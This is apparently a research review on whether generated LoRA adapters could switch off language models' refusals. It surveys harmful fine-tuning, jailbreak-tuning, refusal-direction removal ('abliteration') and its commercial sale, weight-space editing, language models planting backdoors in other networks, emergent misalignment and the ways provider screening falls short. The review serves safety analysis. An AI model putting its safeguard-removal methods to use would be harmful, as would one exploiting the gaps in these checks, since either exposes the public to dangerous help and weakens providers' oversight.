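People can weaken a model's safeguards unintentionally when they fine-tune it. Models often refuse harmless requests, and preference training is a natural way to correct that. When Yoon and colleagues used it on Llama-3.1 8B, the model's refusals of harmless requests fell from 8.8% to 0.4%, but its compliance with harmful ones rose from 11.3% to 87.3%. Someone might also ask a text-to-adapter system for an assistant that refuses less, without any harmful intent. Nobody appears to have tested whether the resulting adapter would also make the model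 comply with more harmful requests.

Training a LoRA adapter instead of the whole model didn't limit the damage. In the same study, Llama-3.1 8B reached 63.3% compliance after harmless preference training that changed all its weights, and 84.6% when the training changed only an adapter. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) describes a similar gap in models that handle both images and text, and attributes it to LoRA learning more readily from a few harmful examples in the training data. When the researchers removed those examples, the gap mostly disappeared. That can't explain Yoon and colleagues' result, because their data had no harmful examples. LoRA and full fine-tuning also usually need different training settings, which may explain part of the difference.

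### Tests on newer models

Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, attacked the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then allowed customers to fine-tune, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. Jailbreak-tuning trains a model to comply with requests that include a particular jailbreak prompt. Each training set contained 100 harmful examples. Fine-tuning a commercial model cost about $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours.

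Murphy and colleagues scored the answers with StrongReject, which runs from 0 (useless to the person asking) to 1 (as useful as possible). The most effective version of the attack brought every model close to 1. Training on harmful examples alone had left GPT-4o at about 0.35, so earlier studies that used only such examples may have understated what fine-tuning can do. Three of the four OpenAI models checked kept their MMLU scores, while GPT-4.1 mini lost some ability. In several cases, newer models were more vulnerable than older ones.

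Microsoft (2026) reported in February that training on one prompt had reliably removed the safety alignment of 15 open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Its researchers used a reward-based method that developers normally use to improve models' behavior, but rewarded compliance instead. The prompt was fairly mild and did not mention violence or crime, yet OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B became more compliant in every category of a standard safety test. The announcement gives no rates for this increase, so it is stronger evidence that little data is needed than that the safeguards failed completely.

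Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of open-weight models in *TamperBench*. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 models, searched 40 combinations of settings for each, and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general ability test by no more than 10%. Every model reached a StrongReject score above 0.74, including five that researchers had specially hardened against attack. These are worst-case results, and an ordinary attempt would often be less successful, but a person with the weights can keep trying until something works.

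Hossain and colleagues found that, without the limit on how much ability a model could lose, some models scored as harmful but may no longer have been able to give much practical help.

### Laboratory results and documented misuse

All of these studies are laboratory demonstrations in which researchers trained a model, sent it test requests and scored the answers. To avoid helping anyone misuse the results, Lermen and colleagues withheld their weights, dataset and exact method, and Zhan and colleagues worked as part of a testing effort with OpenAI. None of the studies describes a crime or injury that someone caused with a fine-tuned model, so they can't show how often such harm occurs.

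It is much easier to show that models without safeguards are available. Zhan and colleagues used an uncensored version of Llama 2 to write their training answers in 2023, and Mu used a newer one to run the judge comparison described earlier. Both uses were research, which is a reason not to count downloads of such models as misuse.

There would probably be few public reports of misuse even if it were common. Providers may not publish what they find when they monitor customers' models, and usually nobody monitors a model that someone runs at home. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues thought that the models of the time had limited potential for misuse, but they expected later ones to be considerably more dangerous. Their experiment supports the view that safety training wouldn't prevent misuse of such a model after release, though it doesn't show how much harm would follow.

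### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also make a model behave harmfully when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models on the narrow task of writing insecure code and found harmful behaviour in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, found the same effect after training on incorrect answers in many other domains, and with reinforcement learning as well as ordinary fine-tuning. Emergent misalignment also appeared in models that had never had safety training, so it can't simply be a loss of that training. A model could have it while still refusing most openly harmful requests, so measuring only the harmful-compliance rate might miss it.

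Making a model misaligned with an adapter takes little compute. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), each LoRA run that made a model misaligned took 20 to 75 minutes on one data-centre GPU, depending on the model's size.

An adapter generated from a description of a narrow task could cause bad behaviour outside that task, which neither the user nor a reviewer would think to test for. This is more plausible if the meta-training data included tasks with subtly bad answers, which the hypernetwork would learn to reproduce. No study has measured whether this happens.

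### Why so little training is enough

Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes" to a model. Developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to teach refusal, but fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, with five weight updates, made Llama 2 comply with half of the test requests. This result shows that refusal is fragile, but it doesn't show what changed inside the model.

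*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (November 2026) gives more direct evidence. It found that, after harmless fine-tuning, a simple classifier could still tell from a model's internal activations whether a request was harmful, even though the model refused less often. The information apparently remains in the model but no longer leads it to refuse. This isn't conclusive, because a classifier can sometimes pick up information the model doesn't use. If only the link between recognizing harm and refusing has weakened, it should be easy to repair. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) fits this, since it presents a way to patch a fine-tuned model's safety with a single example.

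A model also seems to use much the same mechanism to refuse harmless and harmful requests, so training it not to refuse harmless ones would weaken its refusal of harmful ones. Yoon and colleagues offer good evidence for this from a control experiment. When they kept the harmless questions but didn't specifically train the model against refusing, GPT-4o complied with 21.0% of harmful requests instead of 59.1%. That is still above the 11.9% before training, so something else also contributes. Microsoft's finding that one prompt affected every category of harm also suggests that refusals of very different requests have a lot in common.

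A popular related explanation, which is probably partly right, is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, so a model that starts to comply will generally continue. But those words can't have been the main cause in Yoon and colleagues' experiment. When they changed how the training answers were produced, so that the answers no longer had a specially compliant opening, GPT-4o's compliance fell only to 52.7%.

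For harmless datasets like Alpaca, Qi and colleagues suggested two further causes. The model might forget its safety training as it learns something else, or training it to be more helpful might directly conflict with declining to help. General forgetting is hard to reconcile with the models that lost their refusals but kept their other abilities, though it could still explain some of the smaller losses.

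Emergent misalignment seems to need its own explanation. The leading one is that narrow training on bad answers may strengthen a harmful character the model can already imitate, instead of teaching it a new one. Language models learn to imitate many kinds of character, including villains, during their original training. The OpenAI study of persona features identified a "toxic persona" signal inside a model, and adjusting that signal could increase or reduce misalignment.

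Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did something similar in four open-weight models. Strengthening individual signals made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, while adjusting them in misaligned models returned the rate almost to normal. These changes are strong evidence that the signals affect behaviour. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text related to the signals and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The evidence for a link to particular documents is weaker, because finding related text doesn't show that removing it from training would change the model's behaviour.

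These signals might be a by-product of the fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this possibility by extracting the persona component before any misaligned model exists and comparing its effects with those of random components of the same size. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before narrow training could predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Both results suggest that much of the outcome depends on what is already in the model before fine-tuning.

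*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers a rival explanation, that harmful training may damage the model's ability to keep different characters distinct and stable rather than switch it to a villain. To distinguish the two explanations, the paper proposes training a model on harmful data while preserving its ability to play different characters, then checking whether it still becomes misaligned.

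None of these accounts requires a large change to the weights, which matters for adapters. Earlier work cited in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that different narrow tasks change overlapping low-rank parts of the model, and LoRA makes low-rank changes. A generated adapter could therefore encode a harmful change of this kind. It is much less clear whether a hypernetwork would produce one if its meta-training included no such changes.

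### What providers do now

The most obvious control is to screen the training data. As of March 2025, Microsoft's Azure cloud service automatically checked every dataset, according to its documentation. If the checks found harmful content above a set level, the training job failed and the customer got a list of the categories involved. When Murphy and colleagues ran their tests in 2025, OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock service for Claude 3 Haiku also screened training data, but Google's Vertex AI did not.

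Screening of fine-tuning data has improved since 2023, when OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged only 17 of the 100 openly harmful requests in one of Qi and colleagues' training sets. Better detection was already possible then, since a GPT-4 judge flagged all 100 examples. After Zhan and colleagues disclosed their results, OpenAI began to filter some harmful prompts, which made their attack harder to repeat. In 2026, OpenAI's checks consistently blocked Yoon and colleagues when they tried another published attack on GPT-4.1 models. However, the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) documents that some harmful training sets still pass providers' checks.

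Filters on fine-tuning data can reduce the damage without preventing it. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, Murphy and colleagues found that unrestricted harmful data raised the harmfulness score by around 50 percentage points more than data that could pass other providers' filters. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, the difference was only 10 to 20 points. The same filter may therefore protect one model much better than another. Filters for harmful content also can't catch datasets that contain none.

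A provider can also add its own safety examples to the customer's data. Qi and colleagues found that mixing 100 safety examples with 100 harmful ones lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's compliance rate after training from 91.8% to 23.0%, still well above the original model's 1.8%. The method helped less with harmless data such as Alpaca, where even 1,000 safety examples lowered the rate only from 31.8% to 22.1%.

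Testing the finished model makes more sense than inspecting the data alone, because it can catch damage from any cause. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes an assessment in 13 categories, including violence, self-harm and illicit advice. If too many of the model's answers fail in any category, OpenAI blocks its deployment and tells the customer which categories it failed. Microsoft also tests models on Azure for harmful responses before customers can deploy them.

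These tests have limits too. Qi and colleagues produced a backdoored model that complied with 4.2% of harmful requests without the trigger and 63.3% of those with it, so a test without the trigger would have rated the model as fairly safe. More basically, Yoon and colleagues were able to use models that complied with more than half of their harmful requests. OpenAI describes its 13-category assessment in the guide to supervised training and may not have applied the same checks to preference training. If it did, either the thresholds were too lenient or the test requests were too different from those Yoon and colleagues used.

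Providers can also restrict which models customers fine-tune, and who may do so. OpenAI's guide lists supervised fine-tuning only for the three GPT-4.1 models, which are well behind its current GPT-6 family. Customers therefore can't use this service to remove the safeguards from OpenAI's most capable models. Outside researchers can't use it to test those models either, so it is unknown whether fine-tuning would remove their safeguards as easily.

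OpenAI is now closing the service. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting organizations that had never fine-tuned a model. Since July 2, it has also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From January 6, 2027, the remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will shut down eight days later, along with every fine-tuned version of them. According to Tessl, a software company that quotes OpenAI's email to customers, the stated reason was commercial: newer models follow instructions better, and prompting has become cheaper and faster than fine-tuning.

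For at least one large provider's self-serve customers, the closure will remove a route that researchers had repeatedly shown to be vulnerable. It will not affect open-weight models. Hossain and colleagues point out that the developers of those models cannot enforce checks during or after fine-tuning.

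## Removing refusals without a training run

In 2024, well before text-to-adapter generators appeared, researchers showed that anyone with a model's weights could calculate a small edit that removes most of its refusals, without a training run or any examples of harmful answers. By September 2026, a company was selling access to a large model edited in this way. The extra risk from generated adapters therefore depends on what they add beyond these edits and fine-tuning.

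### One direction inside the model

As a language model reads a request, each layer passes the next a long list of activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in that space, so the further the point lies along it, the more strongly the concept is present.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction that corresponds to refusal in each of 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models stopped refusing most harmful requests when the researchers suppressed the signal along that direction. Adding the signal made the models refuse harmless requests too, and one Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous".

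Because the effect works both ways, the direction probably helps cause refusals rather than just accompanying them. A smaller test on one 1.8-billion-parameter model supports this. Some jailbreaks add a string of odd-looking text to a harmful request, and one such string strongly suppressed the signal along this direction. Two very different attacks therefore seem to interfere with the same part of the model.

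An edit to the weights can make the effect permanent by stopping the model from producing the signal. This edit is called refusal-direction removal, though its users usually call it abliteration. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost at under $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model. That is much less than the $200 limit on the 2023 fine-tuning of Llama 2, but *Badllama 3* reported fine-tuning a model of the same size for under $2.50. The main advantage of the edit is therefore that it needs neither a training run nor a dataset of harmful answers.

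The table shows how often six of the models complied with 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. A system prompt is a standing instruction that comes before the user's request.

| Model | Before the edit | After, with the default system prompt | After, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
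| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama-2's default prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, and with it the edited models still refused most requests. The prompt doesn't protect a model on someone's own computer, because that person can delete it. A host could keep its own prompt in place, but the Qwen results show that this doesn't reliably restore refusals. Further tests suggested that prompt wording didn't fully explain the difference between the Llama-2 and Qwen models.

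The edit had small side effects. On tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics, the largest model in each family lost at most 1.4 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that this test covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. The drop might come from the loss of refusals rather than from general damage.

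Later research has complicated the claim that a single direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those made for safety reasons, because the model lacks an ability, or because the request is unclear. Each kind had its own direction, although the safety-related directions were relatively similar. Strengthening or weakening any of them had much the same overall effect on how readily the model refused, which suggests a shared core. However, some refusal components remained after the researchers removed a direction.

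*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes two other findings from 2025. One group found families of directions that could control refusal. Another found that a model represents a request's harmfulness separately from its decision to refuse, so it can comply with a request while still representing it as harmful. This agrees with the evidence from harmless fine-tuning, where a model still recognized harmful requests afterward but refused fewer of them.

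These corrections matter for understanding refusal and for making it harder to remove. They make less difference to the risk, because removing one direction eliminated most refusals in the models tested, even if other refusal directions exist. Arditi and colleagues caution that their result may not extend to untested models.

### One edit, many copies

The refusal direction depends on the base model's weights, so somebody has to find it separately for each model, but only once. The edited model is an ordinary set of weights, which anyone can copy and run in the same software as the original. People who download it don't need to know how the edit works, or even that the model was edited.

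Most of the cost therefore falls on the person who removes the safeguards. In *Open weights, no brakes*, Vonk (2026) puts the cost of removal at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. If a thousand people used the modified model, that would be $1.20 each, plus the cost of running it. A text-to-adapter system could hardly make refusal removal much cheaper for them.

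The edit also resembles a LoRA adapter mathematically, because it makes a rank-one change to each matrix it modifies and LoRA adapters make low-rank changes. An adapter can therefore represent this kind of change, at least in the matrices it covers. Text-to-LoRA's adapters cover only two attention matrices per layer, whereas the published edit also changed other parts of the model. Even if an adapter can represent such a change, a hypernetwork wouldn't necessarily produce it from a description.

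### A commercial product

Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, California, is named after the technique. On August 31, 2026, it launched a version of GLM-5.3 with many of the usual safeguards removed, according to Wright's Gizmodo article *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (2026). Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 earlier that month, so the edited version took a few weeks at most. Access costs $20 a month, according to Mills's *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (2026).

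The company advertises the model for offensive cybersecurity, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and testing AI agents. Some demand for such a model is legitimate. Wright reports that many customers of Anthropic's Fable 5 had complained that it refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology. An Abliteration spokesperson said that its models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm, but the article doesn't explain how the company enforces this. A company that runs the model on its own servers can filter requests and answers, but someone who downloads an edited copy can run it without any filter.

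Abliteration also claims that the edit leaves GLM-5.3's reasoning, coding and agent abilities unchanged. The coverage includes no independent test of its product, but Anthropic made and tested its own edited version of the model. Wright (2026), in *AI's ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China*, reports that the original scored about 90% on each of three tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, while the edited version scored 3% on JailbreakBench, 2% on HarmBench and 12% on StrongReject. Anthropic also found no significant loss of ability. These results suggest that a method first tested on models with up to 72 billion parameters still worked well on a leading open model in 2026.

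Simple techniques, including abliteration, also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's report on these tests. Users also gain more from an unrestricted model now than they did at the time of the Llama 2 experiments. GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack on a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability.

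Wright reports that US federal law doesn't require developers to build particular safeguards into their models, and that a voluntary scheme for checking new models before release exempts open-source ones. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "alarming" that US companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation. The investor Ejaaz Amahadeen expects a grey market in similar services. Customers of such services don't need to edit weights, or even own hardware that can run the model.

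### Editing weights by instruction

Refusal-direction removal is a fixed method with one purpose. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT described a more flexible method, which they call weight-space programming, in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They gave a general-purpose language model another network's weights and a plain-language instruction, and the model had to read or change those weights without running any ordinary training.

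The main editor was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Without tools, it read the 17,253 weights of a small network and correctly identified the game the network had learned to play. It also wrote small game-playing networks from scratch. In the experiment closest to removing refusals, it had to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, better at mathematics. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the model's score on the MATH-500 test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

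Astra's edit made the model repeat itself less, but didn't teach it mathematics. Qwen3.5-0.8B tends to repeat the same lines until it runs out of space, and 93% of its answers on the test had ended that way. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, found that the edit counteracted a single internal direction linked to this looping. After the edit, only about a third of the answers ran out of space. The model also got much better at following instructions, because looping had been spoiling those answers too.

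*Edits Without Abilities* (2026) places this repair alongside established methods for steering a model along internal directions, including the method behind refusal removal. Looping and refusal both prevent a model from using abilities it already has, and in both cases a small change to one direction removed the obstacle. Astra also tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, another small model, but one that seldom loops, and made no meaningful difference to its mathematics. If this pattern holds, weight-space programming should be better suited to removing refusals than to adding dangerous knowledge that a model lacks. This is an inference from the mathematics experiments, which didn't test refusals.

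Other results suggest that the method can do more than remove refusals. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which the editor received a language model's weights and 16 worked examples of a task, and the edited model then attempted the task without any examples in its prompt. It reports that the edits could match fine-tuning in a comparison covering six tasks and three model families. However, examples in a prompt can also bring out skills that a model already has, so this may still not show that an edit can add a new one.

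Researchers disagree about how impressive the editing is. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, thinks a skilled human researcher could have done every task. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, finds reading weights unaided more interesting than editing them with code. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an editor may find a successful change by searching rather than by understanding the network.

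Barry gives good evidence that much of Astra's work was search. Astra took about 10 hours to settle on its edit and spent about 8 of them choosing which weights to change and by how much. A standard optimization method made those choices in a few minutes, changed an eighth as many weights and scored about the same. A version that used only Astra's choice of layers, and found the direction without a language model, reached 47.8% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same tests.

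The safety risk depends more on whether the edit works and who can make it than on whether the editor understands the weights. A language model adds little for a specialist who already knows the right calculation, but it might greatly help someone who doesn't, because it can choose the method as well as carry it out.

### Language models that plant backdoors

In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) of Shandong University tested whether language models would follow a malicious editing instruction. They gave five language models the weights of three small networks and asked them to add a backdoor to each. One network recognized handwritten digits, another sorted photographs into ten classes, and the third, Qwen2.5-0.5B, sorted news articles into four categories. Each edited network was supposed to choose a category the researchers had specified whenever the input contained a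 particular trigger, such as a white patch in the corner of an image, and to behave normally on all other inputs.

The editors had no examples from the task, couldn't run the network to see what their changes did, and couldn't calculate the gradients that guide ordinary training. The researchers tested each network only after its editor had finished. In the table, "trigger" is the share of inputs containing the trigger that the network put in the chosen category, and "normal" is its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

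| Editor | Digits: trigger | Photographs: trigger | Photographs: normal | News: trigger | News: normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.58% | 1.29% | 91.96% | 0.94% | 94.79% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 90.53% | 100% | 94.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 83.54% | 0.88% | 94.45% |
| Kimi-V3 | 100% | 100% | 85.83% | 0.94% | 80.73% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% | 69.47% | 3.45% | 75.52% |
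| Tencent Hy4 | 100% | 1.29% | 91.60% | 0.99% | 94.75% |

All five editors succeeded on the digit network without reducing its normal accuracy of 94.99%. Only Astra succeeded on all three models, including the news model, the only language model tested. Astra changed six weights in the digit network, 0.75% of the weights in the photograph network and 0.02% in the news model. Training the same backdoor into the photograph network with poisoned data was slightly less reliable, at 94.58%.

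Kimi-V3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash failed to give the news model a working backdoor, but their edits still made it much worse at its job. The size of an edit was a poor guide to its effect. Tencent Hy4 changed almost a hundred times as many weights in the news model as Astra did and achieved nothing. Someone who measured only the size of a change could therefore flag Tencent Hy4's edit and overlook Astra's, which was dangerous.

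These edits made a network choose the wrong label from a short list, and none of them removed a refusal. Even Qwen had to pick a news category instead of writing a free answer. Wang and colleagues mention weakening safety alignment only as a subject for future research. They also lack complete records of the editing attempts, so a score of 100% describes the edited network they tested, not the chance that a new request would succeed. For the same reason, the study can't show how often the editors refused to help.

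In related work, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* that a language model could plan and plant backdoors in other small language models from a plain-language description, with little human guidance.

### What a generated adapter adds

*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) distinguishes networks trained to produce or change weights, such as hypernetworks, from general-purpose language models that work on weights without such training. The table compares both approaches with refusal-direction removal.

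| Method | What the user supplies | What someone must train beforehand | How specific the result can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-direction removal | The weights and some sample requests, or just a download of an edited copy | Nothing beyond the base model | Removes refusals in general and adds no skills |
| Weight-space programming | The weights, an instruction and access to a capable language model | Nothing for the particular task or base model | Can target one fault or one trigger, so far in small networks |
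| Generated adapter | A description or document | A hypernetwork for that base model | Fits the description, within the range of the meta-training |

For removing refusals alone, generated adapters are at a clear disadvantage because somebody must first meta-train a hypernetwork for the base model, which can take days. The direct edit skips this step and can quickly follow a model's release, as it did with GLM-5.3.

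Arditi and colleagues made a similar argument about their own method in 2024. They acknowledged that it made removing safeguards slightly easier, but didn't think it substantially changed the risk of releasing a model's weights, because fine-tuning could already remove safeguards. The same reasoning applies to text-to-adapter generators, perhaps more strongly, since fine-tuning and Arditi and colleagues' method are both established alternatives. However, this argument only applies to people who have the weights.

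Generators have a clearer advantage in speed and variety. A generator can produce a different adapter for each description in under a second, while an abliterated model is the same for everyone who downloads it. Astra's edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B took hours, and an editor would have to start again for each new goal. A generator could therefore save much more work for someone who wanted many specialized models, or one that changed from task to task, than for someone who wanted a single general edit.

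Generators could also change who can influence a model's weights. Refusal-direction removal and weight-space programming both require permission to change the weights, which a host's customers normally don't have. If the host turns customers' descriptions into adapters, those customers gain some influence over the weights without direct access to them. This risk remains even though abliterated models are available elsewhere, particularly if the host's model is more capable than the ones people can download.

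## Whether a generated adapter can switch off refusals

Nobody appears to have directly tested whether a generated adapter can switch off refusals. A search of research papers from June 2025 to December 2026 found no experiment that used a text-to-adapter generator to remove a model's refusals, or that checked whether the generator's ordinary adapters weaken them. The search did not cover blogs or forums, where such a test might have appeared.

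Whether a generated adapter can switch off refusals probably depends most on meta-training, since a hypernetwork learns to produce the kinds of weight change that its training rewards. Experiments on related systems give some indication, although most were designed to make models safer.

### What each kind of meta-training makes likely

A generator that learns by copying existing adapters should be able to produce any kind of adapter in its training library. If the library includes adapters that suppress refusals, a suitable description could lead the generator to produce a similar one. Without such examples, it would have to produce a kind of adapter it wasn't trained on, and generators that learn by copying do poorly on unfamiliar tasks.

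Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *You Snooze, You Lose* that a network can learn this sort of change from examples. They trained pairs of adapters, each pair on one professional field such as medicine or law, and included safety examples for only one adapter in each pair. They then trained a separate network to turn the unsafe adapter into the safe one in a single pass. On adapters it had not seen, the network cut the harmful-compliance rate from about 70% to 13% and kept about 88% of the specialist knowledge.

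The network's input was an adapter rather than text. The base models did not refuse requests to begin with, so the experiment shows that a network can add refusals, but not that it can remove them. Arazzi and colleagues also found that the changes that made a medical adapter and a legal adapter safe had little in common. A copying generator would probably need examples from many fields to control refusals in all of them.

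Supervised training on harmless tasks might weaken refusals by accident, as ordinary fine-tuning does. In *HyperSafe*, Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters for two chat models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on everyday datasets in subjects such as mathematics, code and general knowledge. The adapted models they tested gave harmful answers to between 19% and 31% of harmful requests.

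Text-to-LoRA learned from similar material. Its training tasks came with correct answers, so meta-training rewarded the model for answering and presumably almost never for declining. The vSFT system may favor answering even more strongly, because Wen and colleagues kept only the attempts in which an agent succeeded, which would exclude refusals.

Generated adapters might weaken refusals less than ordinary fine-tuning does. Text-to-LoRA changes only two matrices in each layer, and its hypernetwork has to serve hundreds of tasks, so its adapters may fit each task less closely than separately trained ones would. But fine-tuning on harmless data has removed refusals so often that it would be unwise to assume generated adapters are safe without testing them.

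If Text-to-LoRA does weaken refusals, the wording of the description may not matter much. Most of its improvement on benchmarks seems to come from a general skill it builds into nearly every adapter, and weaker refusals could be part of the same change. Someone who reviewed only the descriptions would then miss the problem.

Context distillation gives more reason to expect refusals to survive, because it trains the adapter to match the prompted model. If that model still refuses a harmful request, an adapter that reproduces its behaviour exactly will refuse too. Developers still use this objective, for instance in *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026).

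By the same reasoning, a text that bypasses a model's refusals when used as a prompt could also produce an adapter that bypasses them. The effect would last as long as the adapter stayed loaded, even if nobody could see the text any more.

Real generators only approximate this objective, and the error could make a model more or less willing to refuse. Doc-to-LoRA's training questions were also about the documents themselves, so its meta-training probably included no check that an adapter preserved refusals.

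*The Override Gap* (Cheng, Shi and Li, 2026) measured some of these side effects with Doc-to-LoRA generators that Sakana AI released. The researchers generated adapters from three documents and gave the adapted models 200 unrelated questions from each of two standard tests. On school mathematics, Gemma 2B's score rose from 10.0% to 13.5%, while Mistral-7B's fell from 13.0% to 10.8%. On TruthfulQA, Gemma's fell from 31.5% to 28.0% and Mistral's rose from 65.5% to 66.7%. These changes are small and go in both directions, which is mildly reassuring, but neither test measures refusals.

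None of these limits applies to someone who deliberately puts harmful requests and compliant answers into the meta-training data. Ordinary fine-tuning can remove many refusals with ten such examples, so a hypernetwork could very likely learn to do the same. But anyone able to meta-train a hypernetwork for a model could also fine-tune that model directly, with far fewer resources. Deliberate meta-training would matter more if that person then published the hypernetwork for others to use.

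### Safety policies as switches

The closest work to a direct test is *Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026). They wanted to let an operator apply different safety rules to different users, for example by age or country. Training a separate model for every combination of eight policies would require 256 models. Putting the policies in the prompt avoids this but makes requests longer. In their tests, requests averaged 2,082 tokens with the policies in the prompt and 577 with generated adapters.

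Eight of the written policies cover harassment, sexual content, violence, self-harm, crime, misinformation, privacy and intellectual property, and a ninth covers harmless requests. A ready-made model turns each policy into an embedding. A small trainable network combines the embeddings, and the operator can leave out any policy by masking it. A hypernetwork turns the combined embedding into an adapter, which uses the same A and B matrices in every layer of the base model.

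To make the training data, Pathmanathan and Huang gave the base model harmful requests under four conditions: with every policy in its prompt, with every policy except the relevant one, with only the relevant one, and with none. The hypernetwork learned to produce adapters that made the model give the answer from the matching condition without any policy in the prompt. In a second stage, they used preference training to make the hypernetwork favour that answer over the one from the opposite condition.

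When an operator masks a policy, the adapter should therefore make the model behave as the base model would without that policy. The hypernetwork's training data contained no examples of how to make the model less safe than that.

The table gives the safety rate, the share of answers that a judging model rated safe. Star 41K is a set of harmful requests, and the test used requests held back from training. DAN is a separate collection that includes jailbreak prompts found in public use. The base models are two versions of Qwen that DeepSeek trained to reason step by step.

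| Condition | Test requests | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Star 41K | 0.708 | 0.800 |
| Generated adapter, all policies on | Star 41K | 0.901 | 0.976 |
| Generated adapter, relevant policy masked | Star 41K | 0.839 | 0.909 |
| Generated adapter, relevant policy masked | DAN | 0.670 | 0.868 |

With every policy turned on, the adapters made both models much safer. They also did slightly better than models trained separately on the policies, which scored 0.845 and 0.970. Pathmanathan and Huang report 0.875 and 0.936 for models given the policies in the prompt, but their paper gives the same two figures for a different condition, so one pair may be a copying error.

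Masking the relevant policy lowered safety, but on Star 41K both models remained safer than the base model. Masking may not explain the entire drop from 0.901 to 0.839, because the masked results come from adapters that had completed only the first stage of training. A comparison by category is better evidence, with safety generally falling in a category when its policy was masked.

Safety hardly changed in some categories. Responses to requests about physical violence stayed relatively safe without the violence policy, and Pathmanathan and Huang attribute this to the base model's training, which had already taught it to refuse such requests. On Star 41K, when the sexual content policy was masked, the model mentioned the policy less often in its reasoning but still gave safe answers.

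The switches also worked in combinations that the hypernetwork had not seen in training. When Pathmanathan and Huang masked the misinformation and privacy policies together, the number of answers in which the 7-billion-parameter model reasoned about misinformation fell from 266 to 61, and the number for privacy fell from 172 to 81. The number for sexual content, which was still on, barely changed, from 97 to 100. But masking privacy and sexual content together raised the number for misinformation from 266 to 359, even though that policy was still on.

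A generated adapter can control safety behaviour selectively, and an operator can turn off protection that the adapter itself added. This is different from removing refusals the base model already had. The experiments used the same fixed policies throughout, so they don't show what the generator would do with a new policy that told the model to comply with harmful requests.

Aliev and colleagues also used a hypernetwork to make models safer, though theirs takes a fine-tuned model's activations as input instead of text. It generates a small side network that checks each request and triggers a refusal for harmful ones. This lowered the rate of harmful answers from 19–31% to below 1% on models the hypernetwork was not trained on, and accuracy on their ordinary tasks stayed within 1% on average.

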